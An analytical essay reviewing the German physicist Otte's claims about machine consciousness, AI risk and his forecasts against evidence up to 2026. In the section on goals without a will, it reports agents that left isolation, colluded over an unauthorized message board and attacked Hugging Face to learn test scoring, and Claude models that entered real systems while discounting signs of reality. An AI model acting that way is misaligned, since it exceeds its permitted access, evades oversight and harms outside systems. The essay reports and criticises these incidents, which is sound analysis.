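Part of *Maschinenbewusstsein* covers what Otte calls the "unbearable concentration of power" through digitalization. In *Physik Journal* he describes the coming fusion of AI and power as a major danger, because its owners will use AI to monitor both technical processes and people. He expects most promises about AI to fail while the surveillance and wrong decisions remain, and concludes that the risks outweigh the opportunities. This conclusion depends on his forecast that AI will deliver little.

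### Living cells

Otte considers the risks of conscious neuromorphic machines manageable because these machines would perceive but not feel or want anything. In APuZ he argued from biology that even a single living cell has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, and must assess which surroundings help or harm it. In higher animals these assessments are feelings, and a will moves the animal towards the states that feel better. Engineers can add or remove a robot's arm, but the robot has no inner sense that the arm belongs to it.

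This explains why he opposes joining machines to living cells. He uses "transhumanism" to mean joining machines with human cells, especially brain cells, though the word usually refers to a movement that wants to extend human abilities through technology. He warns that joining the two could become the greatest harm AI researchers ever do to society, long before any machine surpasses people in intelligence. He adds that nobody forces a society to take this path. In his 2023 Jena talk, Otte again saw new risks for humanity in machines enriched with biological cells.

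Such hybrids now exist. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported growing about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connecting them to the video game Pong. The cells' electrical activity moved the paddle, and the rallies became longer when the cells received feedback about hits and misses. In 2025 Cortical Labs, the company behind the experiment, began selling a computer that contains living human neurons. Better play in Pong is not evidence of a will, but whether larger cultures could suffer is a serious question even for people who don't accept Otte's physics.

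But his definition is too wide for a ban. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve and lets deaf people hear, and electrodes deep in the brain reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Both join machines to human nerve cells. Otte would have to say how these treatments differ from the catastrophe he fears. The obvious difference would be a will that emerges in the combined system, but it is doubtful that the danger comes from a will, whatever the machine is made of.

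### Trust in wrong answers

In the Jena slides, Otte called it dangerous to believe naively that software AI is infallible, because learning systems often fail on cases unlike their training data. Recent experiments support his warning, even for people who should know better.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors averaged 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for those whose suggestions contained no deliberate errors. The study was small and involved no real patients, but it counts against Otte's hope that people who understand AI will use it sensibly.

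In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 participants to choose between job applicants of different races for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose the groups equally often. A human made every decision, as Otte's rule of 2020 requires, but when the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

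By 2025 Otte had drawn a similar lesson from the war in Gaza, concluding in Physik Journal that a "human in the loop" does not prevent misuse. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about twenty seconds on a target before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking information.

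This improves on his earlier position, because a person who only confirms the software's choice decides very little. It fits poorly with his view of fake news in the same piece, where he expects the next generation to learn that they cannot trust information from strangers. The doctors had been taught about AI's errors and still followed those errors.

### Goals without a will

Otte has consistently dismissed the fear that AI could escape human control. In its press text, Campus Verlag calls the fear of losing our place as the crown of creation completely baseless. In APuZ, Otte wrote that an AI rising against humanity is pure science fiction, because today's systems have no will. Programmers could give a system goals that simulate a will, but then they would be responsible for those goals.

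The usual reply is that a machine can do harm without wanting anything, as long as it pursues a goal capably. Stuart Russell, whose textbook Otte recommends to his readers, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot do this if someone switches it off, so a capable robot has a reason to prevent that, even if it does not fear death. A chess program likewise takes its opponent's queen without any desire to win. Otte's answer about programmers settles who is to blame, but leaves open whether they can predict what the system will do, since most of a modern model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code they write line by line.

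Events in 2026 gave a concrete example to support the reply. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) examined a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

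In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged this reckless and found no attempt at concealment.

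None of these agents needed feelings or a will in Otte's sense, so he is wrong to infer from the absence of a will that control is not a problem. The incidents are still far from the scenario he calls science fiction, because the agents showed no wish to rise against humanity and their developers had set them hacking tasks. His inference also fails for his conscious neuromorphic machines. If their object recognition improves as much as he hopes, they will also be more capable of doing damage in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

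His view of responsibility holds up much better. People chose the goals, built the test environments and made the configuration error, so the companies cannot pass the blame to a model. His proposal that the public choose the fields in which AI is used would also need rules for development, because these break-ins happened during testing, before anyone had deployed the agents in a field the public could have approved or refused.

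## Language models and the test of his predictions, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after *Maschinenbewusstsein* appeared. The second edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies* came out in April 2023, and its table of contents still lists no chapter on language models. Otte gives them seventy pages in the third edition, published in February 2026. He writes there that for many people the age of AI only really began with these systems.

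The chapter explains how a program can represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. A transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, then adjusts each vector to its context. It scores the other words in the text for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds information from each word in proportion to its weight. If two words score 2 and 0, the usual formula gives them weights of e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12. After many such steps, the network calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the program picks one and repeats the process.

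In one of his illustrations, Otte turns the vector for *möchte* ("would like to") towards *Kino* ("cinema"). He had said in *Maschinenbewusstsein* that software would never manage a conversation about a shared trip to the cinema.

Otte has since become more sceptical about the spread of weak AI through technology and society. In 2021 he saw no limits to it, but in 2026 he writes that limits are already in sight. Yet he had put the highest IQ ascribed to any AI in 2021 at 50 to 60, and the third edition includes a chart from the website Tracking AI, where OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on a Norwegian Mensa test in spring 2025. IQ tests are a poor measure of a machine that may have seen the questions in training, but the upward trend is clear.

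### From level 2 to level 3

In 2021 Campus Verlag wrote that the AI of the time could in principle reach only the first two of five levels of intelligence. In Jena in 2023, Otte placed AI on level 3.

The levels in Otte's book are these:

- I1: responding appropriately, like the chess computer Deep Blue
- I2: learning, like AlphaGo or translation programs
- I3: creating knowledge beyond formal deduction and induction
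- I4: perceiving and understanding consciously
- I5: understanding oneself as an "I"

Otte wrote that AI reached "at least" I1 and I2. Under I3, he also mentioned programs that compose music or paint, but called their work pseudo-creativity. The publisher's wording, "in principle only", was therefore stricter than the book's.

The level numbers have not changed since. Otte's third edition has eight levels, but the new ones are all at the top: feelings and will (I6 and I7) and the self-referential intelligence of humans (I8). Software therefore has a higher number because Otte moved it up the scale, not because he renumbered the levels.

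He also made level 3 easier to reach. In 2021 he defined creativity as entering completely new territory and regarded combining familiar things as mere interpolation. On the Jena slides he calls level 3 "rational" or "cognitive" intelligence, and software reaches it by simulating creativity in part. The 2026 version of *Einführung in die Thematik* defines cognitive intelligence as the union of thinking and learning, both of which he had already granted to software. He has not changed the actual limit he sets for software, the step to consciousness at I4.

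Otte's stricter definition of 2021 was better because evidence could count against it. He wrote then that AI had produced almost no correct results beyond combining old knowledge. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, with a proof that an internal Anthropic model had found and they had simplified and strengthened. One result concerns finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time for this must grow roughly with the square of the list's length, and the proof lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The reduction is tiny, but it refutes an assumption on which a good deal of theory rested. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed a month later. Otte could say that such proofs only combine known steps, but that is also true of proofs by human mathematicians.

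### Outside the training data

Otte's main practical complaint about learning systems is about extrapolation, or answering cases outside the range of the training data. On one Jena slide he calls such answers "very often" wrong, and on a later one "mostly" wrong.

A small example supports his point. Suppose a network learns y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1. Many common networks continue in a straight line beyond their last data point. If that line has the true curve's slope at x = 1, which is 2, the network predicts 1 + 2·9 = 19 for x = 10, while the correct value is 100.

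But with pictures, almost everything is extrapolation. Suppose, for simplicity, that all brightness values are independent. With 1,000 training images, a new image's value at any one position has a 999/1001 chance of falling between the lowest and highest training values. A small colour image has about 150,000 such values, so the chance that all of them fall within the range is (999/1001)^150,000, or roughly 10^−130. Real pixels depend on their neighbours, so the true probability is higher. Still, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun found in 2021 that practically no new image in standard collections is a weighted average of the training images. Networks still classify most of these new images correctly.

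Neural networks can fail when the kind of case changes. A network that has seen cows only on pastures may miss a cow on a beach. Otte's warning makes sense for such changes, but his phrase "mostly wrong" is far too strong as a claim about everything outside the training range.

### Five pictures of a cat

One of Otte's arguments about performance is what he calls the small data paradox. According to the Jena slides, people need up to 1,000 times fewer examples than deep-learning systems to do a task equally well. A person learns to tell cats from dogs from 3 to 5 pictures, while a network needs 3,000 to 5,000. A person learns to drive with at most 1,000 kilometres of practice, but an AI has driven more than a million and "is still not autonomous". Otte explains the difference by claiming that the brain can store data in consciousness as well as in its tissue.

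In his 2024 article, Otte says that children need 5 to 10 pictures to learn, and that people with 1,000 kilometres of practice can drive without error in all areas, even in situations they have never encountered. But new drivers have far more accidents per kilometre than experienced ones.

More importantly, the comparison leaves out most of what the person has already learned. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At one image per second, the child has seen about 58 million images before the five pictures of cats. The network in Otte's example starts with random settings and has not yet learned to detect edges or shadows.

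A network that has already had long general training also needs few or no examples for a new task. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP then classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, with 76 per cent accuracy, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that come with the test. In 2020 Brown and colleagues had similarly shown that GPT-3 could learn new language tasks from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its internal settings.

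The games in the ARC-AGI-3 test are less likely than these tasks to resemble something in the training data, because they are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the test started in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which runs on digital chips, had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

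Otte is still right about the total amount of data. By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of about thirteen. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in training, around 3,000 times as much, and newer models have used many trillions. For language, the gap is therefore wider than his factor of 1,000, and machines can learn from a few examples only after training on this scale.

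Nobody has fully explained the difference. Evolution has shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years, and children can touch things, ask questions and get corrections from adults. These are plausible reasons, and none of them requires energies that are not real numbers. Otte would have to show that consciousness helps people learn quickly, but so far he has shown only that people are conscious and that they learn quickly.

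### Did ChatGPT need too little data?

In May 2024 Otte used the same idea to suggest that ChatGPT might already use hypercomplex system states, his proposed physical basis of consciousness, "if only marginally". He argues that a network normally needs many more training examples than free parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but that ChatGPT no longer meets this condition and "somehow" works anyway. He takes this as a hint of such states because he regards learning from little data as a mark of conscious systems.

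Published figures do not support the premise. OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter and training token counts for ChatGPT, but its predecessor GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Each token counts as an example because the network has to predict it from the ones before it. Meta's smaller Llama 3 model, released a month before Otte's article, had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 examples per parameter.

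Many image networks do have more parameters than examples, and they work well too. The usual explanation starts with the fact that training does not pick at random among the settings that fit the data. For example, a model with two parameters, a and b, might predict a·x₁ + b·x₂ and be trained on a single example, in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2. Any a and b that add up to 2 will fit, including 100 and −98. But the usual training method starts near zero and changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. Here the effects are equal, so a and b grow together and both stop at 1. For the new inputs 1 and 0.9, this solution predicts 1.9, while 100 and −98 would give 11.8.

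Belkin and colleagues described the wider pattern in 2019. As a model gets more parameters, its errors on new cases first fall, then rise to a peak where it can only just fit all its training examples, and then fall again. Researchers still argue about why large networks find such good solutions. But the pattern also appears in linear models simple enough to analyse by hand, so it is not evidence of new physics.

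The suggestion also contradicts what Otte says elsewhere. In the conversation that Wendland and colleagues transcribed, he said that digital computers may have traces of consciousness at the atomic level but that "we cannot use them". On the Jena slides, five months before the article, he said that digital computers develop no usable phenomena of consciousness because their complexity lies in the mathematics. In 2026 he again ruled out classical computers.

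His denial is the more plausible of the two positions. A digital chip keeps pushing every voltage back to a clear 0 or 1. Engineers can copy a model's parameters to another machine and get the same answers, apart from small rounding differences that depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. This leaves a hypercomplex state no role in producing the answers, and if it did change one, the change would look like a calculation error.

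If Otte kept the suggestion, his theory would also be very hard to test, because he could attribute software's failures to a lack of consciousness and its unexpected successes to a little consciousness.

### Two experiments on quantum computers

Otte's research programme, which the Jena slides date from 2010 to 2028, now includes quantum computers. A short Goethe-Institut profile also says that he develops AI processes on them. He planned two experiments.

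The small-data experiment would use a quantum neural network, a quantum circuit whose operations are adjusted during training, much like the parameters of an ordinary neural network. Otte wanted to run it on a machine from IBM or the German company Q.ANT, train it on very few examples, and compare it with an ordinary network on several tasks, including image classification.

A win for the quantum machine would not show that hypercomplex states exist. Caro and colleagues used standard quantum mechanics to prove in 2022 that the extra error on new cases is at most roughly proportional to √(T/N), where T is the number of adjustable operations and N the number of examples. A circuit with few adjustable operations can therefore manage with few examples without hypercomplex states. A win is also not very likely at present. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld tested twelve popular quantum models on 160 small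 datasets in 2024, and standard classical methods did better overall.

Comparing the quantum computer with an exact simulation of it would be more informative. An ordinary computer can simulate a circuit of 30 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and the simulation contains all of standard quantum mechanics but no hypercomplex states. If the real machine repeatedly needed fewer examples to learn than its simulation did, Otte would have a remarkable result.

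Otte's other experiment would look for correlations between two unconnected quantum computers 6,000 kilometres apart. With 10,000 pairs of yes-or-no results, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.01, so a value of 0.05 would be worth investigating. But two machines from the same manufacturer may share software or a maintenance schedule, which could also produce a correlation. To exclude this, someone else should decide at random when the first computer runs its special calculations. Light takes 20 milliseconds to travel the distance, so a genuine effect that arrived sooner would contradict the physical principle that no signal can travel faster than light.

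The slides contain plans and no results. In May 2024 Otte wrote that experimental data to distinguish systems with hypercomplex states from others were still missing, and he promised a "Turing test for consciousness" in later articles. He already said that the test would measure performance, and that a system that can use such states must do better than one that cannot.

### The forecasts

Otte has made more checkable predictions than most people who write about machine consciousness. His 2020 predictions come from the podcast, and his 2021 predictions come from *Maschinenbewusstsein*.

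| Date | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First traces of consciousness on neuromorphic computers in "two, three years" | Missed. In 2026 Otte again expects that it could happen "in the next years" |
| 2020 | A machine equal to humans in "two, three hundred years" | Open. In 2026 he writes of decades or even centuries |
| 2021 | Software AI will never drive fully autonomously | Wrong for mapped cities, open for driving everywhere |
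| 2021 | No fully autonomous production cars for unknown terrain, even in ten years | Open until 2031 |
| 2021 | Software AI will never operate alone | Weakened by experiments on animal organs, open for whole operations on patients |
| 2021 | Software AI will never discuss a shared cinema visit with a person | Wrong about the conversation |
| 2025 | Even in 50 years, no robot will fetch us a coffee at home | Open until 2075, but already doubtful |

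The missed forecast about machine consciousness is the most awkward for Otte because it concerns his own field. He had added that colleagues in the United States or China would achieve it if his team did not.

His forecast that a machine equal to humans will take centuries rests on little more than the difficulty of the task. He told Wendland that technology may advance exponentially, but that the problems are "exponentially complicated" too, and he admitted that he could not imagine how anyone would build such a machine. This is weak evidence, because he also could not imagine software talking about a film, which language models can now do.

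In a podcast released on 29 September 2020, Otte said that a carmaker's vehicles would never be fully autonomous with current technology. Nine days later Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public near Phoenix. It has since expanded to several other American cities. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

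Waymo's cars stay within areas the company has mapped and can get advice from remote staff, so they do not refute Otte's narrower forecast about production cars in unknown terrain. That forecast may well prove right, and it is his best prediction because it has a date and a clear condition.

In the third edition, however, Otte again claims that AI is limited in principle. He argues that algorithmic AI can never overcome certain problems with the complexity of second-order logic, and is therefore unsuitable for fully autonomous driving. Second-order logic permits statements about all properties of things as well as about all things, and no program can list every valid statement in it. But a driver does not need such a list, and Otte would need to show that noticing a cyclist and braking requires solving one of the impossible problems.

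Robots are at an earlier stage in surgery and household work. In 2025 a robot at Johns Hopkins University clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon's help. It succeeded every time, though the organs came from dead animals and the task is only one part of the operation. In the same year the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that tidied kitchens it had never seen, and later one that made espresso for hours. General-purpose language models are less reliable when they control a body directly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported that the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with a simulated humanoid.

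In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Otte still listed small talk and conversation about films among the things AI did worse than people. Two months later, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton, and the model answered questions about details in single scenes. Otte can argue that the model did not *experience* the film, but then his forecast was not about what software can do, and no conversation could have tested it.

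These successes do not show that software is conscious, but they damage an argument that runs through all his forecasts. Otte argues that driving requires real seeing, that real seeing requires consciousness, and that software has no consciousness and therefore cannot drive. If a driverless car crosses San Francisco safely, at least one of these premises is false. He could most easily give up the first premise and say that the car drives without really seeing. He would then have to show, for every remaining task, that software cannot also do it without consciousness. He would also lose his planned evidence for machine consciousness, because a neuromorphic chip that recognized pedestrians unusually well might be doing so without really seeing them.
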